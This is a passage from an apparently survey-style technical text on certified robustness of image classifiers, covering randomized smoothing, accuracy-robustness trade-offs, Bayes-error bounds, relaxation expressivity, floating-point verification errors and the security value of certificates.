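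The gains at large radii are real, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the field has made progress. For someone who needs protection at radius 1.0, CAT-RS is a better choice than plain noise training. But a face-recognition system could have a high average certified radius while consistently failing on some people's faces, and those failures would not be visible in the average.

They propose two replacements. When everyone uses the same number of samples and the same α, papers should report the best certified accuracy at each radius, with σ chosen separately for each radius. When these settings vary, papers should report the distribution of p over the test set, estimated from many samples. Anyone can then calculate the certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires p to be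 at least about 0.81, and 31.6% of test images reach that level for the network that Sun and colleagues trained.

One method is then better than another only if, for every threshold for p from 0.5 to 1, more of its images exceed that threshold. By this standard, none of the specialized methods beats plain noise training on CIFAR-10, because plain noise training has the most images above the lowest thresholds at every σ tested.

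### Limits for ℓ∞ perturbations

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, and the ℓ∞ radius they guarantee shrinks as the dimension grows. For an image with d values, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d, by the conversion in the first section.

On CIFAR-10, a certified ℓ2 radius must be at least 0.44 to cover every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 2/255. The best smoothed network in Sun and colleagues' comparison certifies 59.3% of images at radius 0.5, not far below the 65% that certified training with interval bounds achieves at 2/255. Covering ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. The best smoothed network certifies 23.1% of images at radius 1.75, compared with about 35% for interval-based training and 41.8% for SortNet at 8/255.

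On ImageNet, a given ℓ2 radius covers a smaller change per value, because the images usually have 150,528 values. A radius of 1.5 covers a change of just under 1/255 in every value. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 12.2, and with 100,000 noisy copies that requires σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. At tiny radii, smoothing can still do better than interval-based methods because it can use much larger networks. Its best certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is 37.8%, whereas De Palma's distilled network reaches 14.1% at 1/255 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

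Higher resolution does not necessarily make the ℓ∞ guarantee worse. Averaging each block of four pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that first shrinks an image this way can tolerate twice the σ. Cohen and colleagues prove that its certified ℓ2 radius also doubles. But the larger image has four times as many values, which doubles √d, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

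Changing the type of noise does not generally avoid the problem. Three 2020 papers, led by Blum, Yang and Kumar and cited by Mohapatra and colleagues, prove limits on what smoothing can certify. For broad families of noise, the largest ℓ∞ radius that can be certified from the class probabilities alone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d, unless the noise grows to compensate. A method that also uses the network's structure could in principle certify more, but smoothing can handle very large networks because it doesn't need that information.

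## Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Certified networks could lose accuracy because of the data, the number of training examples or the method of proof. If the classes overlap, or if only fragile features distinguish them, the loss is unavoidable because no classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the training set is too small or the proof method too restrictive, such a classifier may exist, but current methods may not find it. The evidence suggests that much of the loss on CIFAR-10 is avoidable at a radius of 2/255, but the question is still open at 8/255.

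Any limit on robust accuracy is also a limit on certified accuracy.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features has a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

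With p = 0.95, d = 100 and η = 0.3, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 62% of the time. The average of all 100 has a mean of 0.3y and a standard deviation of 0.1, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.6 can shift every weak feature by 0.6 against the label. The average then has a mean of −0.3y, and its sign is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost 5 points lower than that of the weak-feature average.

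Tsipras and colleagues prove that a compromise does not help much. If the radius is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

This happens because attacked inputs resemble a rare kind of clean input. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong, but the weak features together usually indicate the right class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on the rest. After the attack, the strong and weak features disagree in the same way on 95% of inputs, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five, so it is right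 on at most 19% of inputs.

More training data cannot remove this conflict, because the theorem also covers a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution. The conflict does disappear if the radius is small enough. At a radius of 0.1, the average of the weak features is still right 97.7% of the time under attack, which is better than the strong feature. Whether the theorem applies to photographs therefore depends on how the radius compares with the differences between classes.

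Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in linear classifiers for MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while robust training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. When they included more of the weakly correlated pixels in ordinary training, accuracy rose and robustness fell. They also varied the size of the training set. Adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy when there were few images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when there were more, which a simple shortage of data would not explain.

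### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that common image datasets do not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

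| Images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Radius they consider typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The training distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. Every distance is more than twice the radius, so the balls around images of different classes do not overlap. For the CIFAR-10 training images, the balls do not overlap up to a radius of 0.106, or 27/255.

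When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification.

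However, building this classifier requires every image that belongs to each class, including images nobody has taken yet. If it is built from only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) reports that such classifiers reach only about 35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The measurements are also weak evidence about whether the underlying distributions overlap, because random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly always far apart, even if they come from overlapping classes. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' task, with the values of p, d and η used above. The chance that two examples with different labels differ by at most 1.2 in every one of the 100 weak features is about 10⁻²⁵. There are about 600 million pairs with different labels,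 so the whole sample would almost certainly be separated by more than twice the attacker's radius of 0.6. It would pass Yang and colleagues' test, although the theorem proves that accuracy and robustness conflict on new data.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns distributions, while their measurements concern samples. They argue that images close to another class must be rare because none appear in the test sets, but the calculation above weakens that argument. The measurements do show that the images in these benchmarks never require contradictory answers, so a network can in principle be accurate and robust on all of them.

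### An upper bound from overlapping classes

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to calculate the limit that overlap between classes places on certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. It is above zero when identical inputs can have different labels, because a classifier must give them the same label.

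Suppose an input is a single number. Class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1, class B is spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.9, and both are equally common. A tenth of all inputs lie in the overlap, where half belong to each class, so the Bayes error is 5%. A classifier with a boundary at 0.95 achieves it. At radius 0.05, this classifier is not robustly correct on any input between 0.9 and 1, because they all lie within 0.05 of the boundary. Its robust accuracy is therefore 90%, and no other boundary does better. Requiring robustness does not reduce clean accuracy here, because the same boundary is best for both.

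Clean accuracy falls when the best boundary for robustness differs from the best boundary for accuracy. For example, an accurate classifier can give a small group of class B inputs its own region, surrounded by class A inputs. If that region is narrower than the perturbation ball, none of the B inputs can be robust. A classifier built for robustness may then do better to label the whole area A, even though this misclassifies the B inputs.

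Zhang and Sun describe robust training as fitting a blurred version of the data, in which every input moves to a random point in its ball and keeps its label. They prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. On two artificial two-dimensional datasets, blurring at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24% on the first and from 5.39% to 9.66% on the second, where it also changed which class was most common near the centre.

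To compute the bound, they count every blurred input too close to the best classifier's boundary as an error. For the remaining inputs, they add the probability that the label differs from the most likely one. On the first artificial dataset, this limits certified accuracy to 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%.

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the limit on certified accuracy is 67.49%. The best published result that Zhang and Sun compare it with is 62.84%, which would leave room for less than 5 points of improvement. The limit falls further as the radius grows.

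### How reliable is the 67.49% estimate?

The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each training image and adds up the bumps for each class. The width of the bumps determines how much the classes appear to overlap. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are closer than 54/255. Balls of radius 2/255 around two images can touch only if the images are within 4/255 of each other, so the training images themselves produce no overlap at this radius, and all of the estimated overlap comes from the bumps spreading into the space between them.

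The formula can also give too low a limit when the distribution is known exactly. Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1.22 to 2.22, with a radius of 0.1. A boundary at 1.11 classifies every input correctly and robustly, so the true limit is 100%, but the formula gives 98.4%. This is because the formula first blurs the distribution, which moves some inputs into the gap between the classes, and then requires robustness around their new positions. In effect, it applies the perturbation twice, whereas certified accuracy applies it only once, to the original test image.

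Zhang and Sun answer the argument from separation by pointing out that photography and compression destroy information, so some images have no certain label. Human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. This is weak evidence that uncertain labels greatly limit accuracy, because a single dissenting annotator makes a label uncertain, while certified accuracy is measured against only the one label recorded in the dataset. Zhang and Sun estimate the Bayes error for CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images at between 3.1% and 5.2%. Even the lower figure would limit clean accuracy to 96.9%, but an ordinary CIFAR-10 network used by Bai and colleagues reaches 97.25%.

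Human vision is another reason to doubt the estimate. Prach and Lampert point out that people classify images accurately, since human judgement supplies the correct labels, and that small perturbations do not affect their answers. The bound applies to any way of labelling images, including people's. A limit of 67.49% would therefore imply that people could get almost a third of the images wrong after a change of 2/255. Nobody has proved that human vision is robust, but changes this small are very hard to see. Tsipras and colleagues note, however, that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. That could explain the loss of the last few points of clean accuracy, but not a limit as low as 67.49%.

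### A result above the bound

The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for a ReLU network at this radius is 65.20%, which their own method achieves. That is still below the bound, but a result from randomized smoothing appears to exceed the bound.

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. The model tries to remove noise from the image once for each class, guided by the class name, and picks the class that gives the most accurate reconstruction. Chen and colleagues extend this method to noisy images so they can apply randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier has a clean accuracy of 91.2%, and its certified accuracy is 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5.

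An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 2/255, so certified accuracy at 2/255 is at least 70.7%, 3.2 points above the bound. Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, so the margin of error is about 3.9 points and this comparison alone is not conclusive. But an ℓ2 radius of 0.435 is enough to cover these perturbations. Linear interpolation between the results at radii 0.25 and 0.5 gives about 74% at 0.435, which would exceed the bound by more than the margin of error.

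Networks trained with interval bounds for a radius of 2/255 have clean accuracies of around 80%, about 10 points below an ordinary network of the same design. The diffusion classifier certifies more images and has a clean accuracy of 91.2%, so a 10-point loss at this radius is not inherent in the data. However, certifying one image took at least a hundred million evaluations of the diffusion model.

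The limit on accuracy is also higher under a weaker guarantee, which allows the classifier's answer to change in a small share of the ball, for example 1% of its volume. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves that the limit rises with the permitted share, and that the best classifier gives each input the most common answer in its neighbourhood. This guarantee is more useful against random noise than against an attacker, who could search for the inputs where the answer changes.

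### Robust classifiers may need more examples

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a training set may not contain enough information to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves this for two classes with Gaussian features.

Suppose an input has 10,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 5 and a mean of 1 or −1 that changes sign with the label. A simple learner estimates the means by multiplying each training example by its label and averaging the results, then uses the estimates as the weights of a linear classifier. The table shows its approximate accuracy on new inputs, with and without an attack of ℓ∞ radius 0.5.

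| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 99.9% | 0% |
| 4 | above 99.9% | 30% |
| 10 | above 99.9% | 99% |
| Exact means known | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. The noise largely cancels out when the classifier adds up 10,000 features of a new input, so clean accuracy is high. But an attacker can shift every feature in the direction that moves the sum toward the wrong class, and then the effects of the noisy weights add up instead of cancelling. Averaging more examples reduces the noise.

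Schmidt and colleagues describe a setting where one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, but any algorithm needs more for robust accuracy. The number needed grows roughly as ε²√d, where d is the number of features. Their lower bound is within a constant times log d of the number known to suffice. A classifier that is both accurate and robust always exists in this setting, so enough data removes the obstacle, which it cannot do in Tsipras and colleagues' task.

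The number of examples needed for robust training depends on the type of data. If every feature is 1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many examples, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to 1 or −1 needs only one example. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this explains why robustness is easier on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, where adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed.

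The gap between clean and robust learning can be much larger in theory. For any size of training set, Prach and Lampert construct a family of tasks in which an accurate classifier is easy to learn and a perfectly robust one exists, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. The perfectly robust classifier uses only the signs of certain features, which small perturbations cannot change, and applies a rule that turns those signs into a label. If the rule is arbitrary, an algorithm can learn the labels only for combinations that appear in the training set, and 40 features have about a trillion combinations. Photographs are unlikely to follow an arbitrary rule, so the theorem proves that a shortage of data can cause the loss of accuracy, but not that it does so for photographs.

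Experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a shortage of training data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood a ten-step attack at 8/255 on 93% of training images but only 44% of test images, so it was large enough to be robust around nearly all the images it had seen. Adding dropout to TRADES, a training method that penalizes changes in the output within the ball, raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at about 84.5%. On SVHN, TRADES with dropout and a different setting reached 94.1% clean accuracy, only 2.6 points below ordinary training.

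Overlapping classes could produce the same gap between training and test images, because a large network can memorize labels it could not have predicted. If so, more data would help much less. In the work covered earlier, doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy, and generated images raised both clean and certified accuracy for several designs. These gains suggest that current networks have not reached a limit set by the data, but they do not show where that limit is. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research, reports that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution.

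### What can convex relaxations express?

Proof methods could limit accuracy even with unlimited data. Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are convex relaxations, which replace the exact set of values that neurons can take with a larger, simpler set. Training against a bound computed from this larger set favours networks for which the bound is tight, and for some functions no such network exists.

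For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For inputs between −1 and 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so interval bounds give an upper limit of 2 for the sum, although |x| never exceeds 1. If the margin is 1.5 − |x|, it is always at least 0.5 and the network is robust over this range, but the interval lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so it can't certify that robustness.

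No other ReLU network for |x| solves the problem completely. For the upper limit to be exact on every range from −t to t, each neuron that affects the result would need the same value at both ends of the range. In the first layer, a neuron's input is a linear function of x, which has the same value at both ends only if it is constant. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved more general limits in 2021. They showed that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove.

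A larger network can still come as close as we like. We can cut |x| into ten slices of height 0.1 and compute each slice separately, using two ReLUs in the first layer and one in the second. With s_k = ReLU(10x − k) + ReLU(−10x − k), the sum

0.1 × Σ [1 − ReLU(1 − s_k)], for k from 0 to 9,

equals |x| for every x between −1 and 1. Each slice has an upper limit of 0.1, so intervals now give the correct limit of 1 for the whole range. On smaller ranges the limit is at most 0.05 too high. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that a suitable ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region in this way, with interval bounds as close to the true range as desired. The cost is size, since this network has 30 hidden neurons instead of 2. The theorem also provides no training method that would find such networks.

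Linear relaxation is exact for |x| with the original two neurons. Between −1 and 1, the upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x), and they sum to 1, the true maximum of |x|. Functions of several inputs are harder. The larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5, while the true maximum is 1. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024), Baader, Müller and colleagues proved that tighter relaxations can be exact for more functions of one input. But for some simple functions of several inputs, no network makes even the tightest relaxation of individual neurons exact.

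These theorems do not limit what a complete verifier can certify, because it can split a problem into cases. In the last example, splitting into x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ gives the exact maximum of 1. The limits matter mainly during training, which relies on relaxations without splitting. Even there, limited expressive power only partly explains the loss of accuracy, because tighter relaxations can express more than intervals but often train worse networks.

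Melis and colleagues' results also suggest that training causes most of the loss. At 8/255, their certified network withstands AutoAttack on 36.69% of images, and the verifier certifies 35.84%. Better verification could therefore add less than one point to the network's certified accuracy. The adversarially trained network it learned from has the same architecture, but its clean accuracy is 19.86 points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.3 points higher.

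### Mixing an accurate and a certified network

Bai and colleagues try to recover clean accuracy by combining two already trained networks, one accurate but fragile and the other certifiably robust. The mixed classifier averages their class probabilities, with weight α on the robust network and 1 − α on the accurate one.

In the worst case, an attacker makes the accurate network give all its probability to a wrong class. The mixed answer remains the same if the robust network's lead over every rival class stays at or above

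(1 − α) / α

throughout the ball. The lead cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee requires α to be at least one half. With α = 0.8, the required lead is 0.25.

This requirement reduces the certified radius. If the robust network has a bounded Lipschitz constant, its certified radius is proportional to its lead at the original image. With a lead of 0.8 and α = 0.8, only 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 of the lead counts towards the radius after mixing, so the radius is 31% smaller. The accurate network can change the robust network's prediction only where the lead is below 0.25, and those images have no certificate after mixing. Any gain in clean accuracy therefore comes from images without a certificate.

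Bai and colleagues report that the mixture halved the robust network's clean errors while keeping 80% of its accuracy under attack. The robust network's lead averaged 0.767 on attacked CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly and 0.434 on clean images it misclassified. The accurate network could therefore correct many clean errors without often changing correct answers under attack.

The certified results are less favourable to mixing. Bai and colleagues mixed the ordinary network, which had 97.25% clean accuracy, with a smoothed network. They then compared the mixture with a second smoothed network that used less noise and had the same clean accuracy as the mixture. With certificates based only on the Lipschitz constant, the mixture had more certified images at large radii and fewer at small ones. With the tighter certificates available for smoothing, the second smoothed network had more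 certified images, so reducing the noise was a better way to recover accuracy than mixing.

### What explains the loss at each radius?

The data cannot account for most of the accuracy lost at 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues' diffusion classifier has a clean accuracy above 90% and a higher certified accuracy than any interval-trained network. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 88.67% clean accuracy with the same architecture as their certified one. Both results suggest that most of the loss comes from the method of training and proof. However, the diffusion classifier is also much larger and slower, so it is still unknown whether a small, fast network could do as well.

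At 8/255, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 12 points without proving robustness. The gap between results on training and test images and the gains from extra data suggest that a lack of examples causes part of this loss. Fragile features like those Tsipras and colleagues describe could cause another part, but no measurement so far separates the two causes. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 20 more points in networks of the same design. The training method causes this further loss, since the data and architecture are unchanged, but nobody has yet built a certified classifier that avoids it at this radius.

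## How far can a reported certified accuracy be trusted?

A certified accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of test images, and its meaning depends on the norm, the radius and the software used to compute it. Even an accurate figure covers only changes inside the perturbation ball, and a deployed system may face larger or different changes.

### Sampling error

Suppose a network is correct and certified on a share p of n randomly chosen test inputs. The usual 95% interval for its certified accuracy on all inputs from the same source is

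p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The table gives the margin of error when p is 60%.

| Test inputs | Margin of error (points) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 500 | ±4.3 | 55.7% to 64.3% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | 57.0% to 63.0% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

The formula does not work for very small samples or for shares near 0% or 100%. A network with a certified accuracy of 26% would score zero on a sample of ten images about 5% of the time. Melis and colleagues' estimate of about zero for an adversarially trained network used ten images, so it does not rule out a certified accuracy as high as 26%.

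Comparing two networks on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose one network certifies 6,450 of 10,000 images, another certifies 6,400, and they disagree on 1,000. The difference is 0.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.6, so it could be due to chance. If they disagreed on only 400 images, the margin would be about 0.4 and the same difference would be statistically significant. Readers can do this calculation only if researchers publish the result for each image.

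These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the choice of test images, not for variation between training seeds or bias from tuning on the test set.

### What to check before comparing two figures

Two certified accuracies are comparable only if they agree on the following points.

| Check | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Norm | The same number describes balls of very different size in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. |
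| Radius | The better network at one radius can be the worse one at another. |
| Pixel scaling | Software for CIFAR-10 often divides pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.25. A radius of 8/255 applied after this step is only about 2/255 on the original scale. |
| Verifier | A weaker verifier certifies fewer images for the same network. |
| Time limit | Images that reach the limit count as uncertified, even if the network is robust there. |
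| Correctness | A certified fraction includes wrong answers that stay the same throughout the ball, but certified accuracy excludes them. |

The effect of the time limit depends on the network and the radius. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracies of 35.49% and 34.60% for two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left about 1.3% of images unresolved for each, compared with 6.6% and 14.3% for the two networks at 2/255. Two Tiny ImageNet networks have certified accuracies of 27.81% and 28.35%, with 2.4% and 4.0% of images unresolved. Those unresolved shares are several times the 0.54-point gap in certified accuracy between the two Tiny ImageNet networks, so a better verifier could change their ranking.

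For randomized smoothing, the number of noisy copies and the permitted error probability take the place of the verifier and the time limit.

### The same images in two norms

On CIFAR-10, a certificate at the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, does not imply one at the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, or vice versa. By the conversion in the first section, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 reaches an ℓ2 distance of (2/255) × √3072, or about 0.43. The ℓ2 certificate therefore covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255, a third of the ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ∞ certificate covers ℓ2 changes only up to 0.008, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on one value.

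Ignoring the norm can reverse a comparison between networks. The largest LipNeXt network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, almost 17 points above the 65.08% that the network trained by Melis and colleagues reaches at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. But covering ℓ∞ changes of nearly 2/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 108/255, where LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 55.8%, about 9 points below the other network's. The 55.8% is only a lower bound on LipNeXt's accuracy under those ℓ∞ changes, since LipNeXt may withstand them on images where its ℓ2 certificate is too small to prove it.

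### Rounding errors

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect on the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the function always rises with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 when x is 0.000003 larger. The order of operations also affects rounding, so the same network can produce slightly different scores on different machines.

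Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such errors to find adversarial examples inside certified balls. They trained small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took 32 images from each dataset on which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved robustness. They then proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness.
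2. They used MIPVerify to find an input in the ball where the margin was almost as small as possible.
3. They made tiny random changes to that input, staying inside the ball, until rounding errors changed the network's answer.

They tried this with five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The success rate was 10% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. It was highest, at 32 of 64 cases, for Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors.

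Jia and Rinard deliberately created images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these rates do not mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are false. In every successful case, the margin before the random changes was at most 0.00032. Few ordinary test images are likely to have a smallest margin this close to zero, so rounding probably has little effect on certified accuracy. Rounding matters more when an attacker can choose inputs with such small margins.

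Looser bounds give some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard also built a network that CROWN falsely certified. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks that detect the order and precision of the operations on the machine running them, and used these networks to mislead every verifier they tested. A proof is therefore weak evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier unless the proof also covers the arithmetic of the machine that will run the network.

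Jia and Rinard point out that verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary provides no guarantee against numerical error, since the error has no known limit. They suggest that verifiers round every bound in the safe direction and state which implementations their proofs cover. Another option is to restrict weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding can remove the numerical errors completely.

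### How often are verifiers wrong?

Manino and colleagues tested whether eight existing general-purpose software verifiers could handle rounding in neural networks. They wrote 912 short C programs containing parts of networks or whole small ones. Each program had a property to check, and they either knew the correct answer or took it from earlier verification. Averaged over the tools, 11% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive.

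Le and Cao cite the 3% as evidence that neural network verification is unreliable, but none of the eight tools is a specialized verifier like α,β-CROWN. The 3% also includes inconclusive runs in the total. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong. In 215 of these errors, a tool reported a violation of a property that holds, which would lower a certified accuracy. The other ten were false proofs, which would inflate it, and all ten came from one tool.

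Specialized verifiers also disagree on borderline cases. Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 verification contest describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organizers therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 0.000001. Under the lenient rule, the number of results counted as wrong rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 2 to 20 for CORA. α,β-CROWN had no wrong results under either rule.

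A property can hold exactly but fail when a tolerance loosens its conditions, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. In 2026, the contest organizers ran all counterexamples with the same fixed software versions, and only an exact violation could overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues count one wrong result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 problems, and 94 for NeuralSAT. The contest also includes problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. These problems can expose a tool that issues false proofs.

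### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet certifies 41.78% of images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2024, its leading entries exceeded 70% at the same radius, roughly 30 points above SortNet's certified figure.

Such a gap can arise partly because the verifier fails to certify some robust images and partly because the attacks miss some adversarial examples. For the certified network of Melis and colleagues, these two effects together account for less than one point, and replacing certified training with adversarial training adds only about 5 points. Most of the rest probably comes from the much larger networks and training sets that the leading RobustBench entries use.

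The true robust accuracy of the leading entries may be lower than their accuracy under attack. But for a network with 70% accuracy under attack to have a true robust accuracy below SortNet's certified accuracy, the attacks would have to miss adversarial examples on more than 28% of all images. Someone who mainly expects known attacks would therefore have good reason to prefer the uncertified network. Certification is more valuable when a new attack could cause serious harm before anyone notices it.

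### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, mainly because the certified answer may already be wrong. If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the system, the system may certify a wrong label for it, and the operator has no correct label to compare.

At the input (1, 0.5), the linear classifier from the first section has a margin, 3x₁ − 4x₂, of 1 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.2. An attacker who can move the input by 0.3 can change it to (0.82, 0.74), where the margin is −0.5. The classifier's answer is now wrong but still has a certified radius of 0.1. An operator who sees only the altered input and its certificate cannot tell that the input was changed.

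The certificate is still informative if the operator can limit the size of an attack. If no attacker can move an input by more than 0.08, then a certified radius of 0.1 around the received input also covers the original input, so the model gives both the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that an attacker with a known limit cannot change the answer, but note that the answer may have been wrong before the attack.

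Certified accuracy on a test set avoids part of this problem because it is computed from unaltered images with known labels. If a network has a certified accuracy of 65% and the images in use resemble the test set, it will classify at least about 65% of them correctly, whatever an attacker does within the radius. The operator cannot tell from this figure which answers are correct.

Cullen and colleagues also object that certified radii are often too small to cover every imperceptible change. They find the radii hard to interpret as well, because a radius of 2 around an input might contain every other example or none, depending on the data. They add that an attacker who can see the certified radii may find adversarial examples more easily. More broadly, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, making certificates "security theater".

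Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that any added protection is an improvement, even if incomplete. They answer that false confidence could cancel the benefit, especially when decision-makers don't understand the technical limits. Whether it does depends on how people respond to certificates, and they present no evidence from users or deployed systems. They call for studies of the question and point to research on differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where similar concerns have arisen.

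A second reply they discuss is that these methods are still for technical users, and that later work can adapt them for a wider public. They respond that even technical users need clear statements of what a certificate covers.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang argue that decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm need the provable guarantees that certification gives, and they recommend less demanding diagnostic methods for less critical decisions. But they describe certification as one tool within a larger safety process that includes regulation and clear accountability. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* also defends certification, partly because it ends the cycle in which new attacks break old defences. Neither argument depends on a certificate being sufficient for security, so the disagreement is mainly about how much a partial guarantee is worth and how researchers should describe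 it.

### Changes outside the ball

Many ordinary changes to an image are far larger than the usual radii:

- Rotating a picture by a few degrees moves its edges. Where a white pixel replaces a black one, the value changes by 1, about 32 times the ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.
- Fog that brightens every value by 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 in ℓ∞ and about 5.5 in ℓ2. The largest of the three common ℓ2 radii for Lipschitz networks is 0.42.
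- A sticker covering five by five pixels can change 75 values by up to 1, an ℓ2 distance of as much as 8.7.

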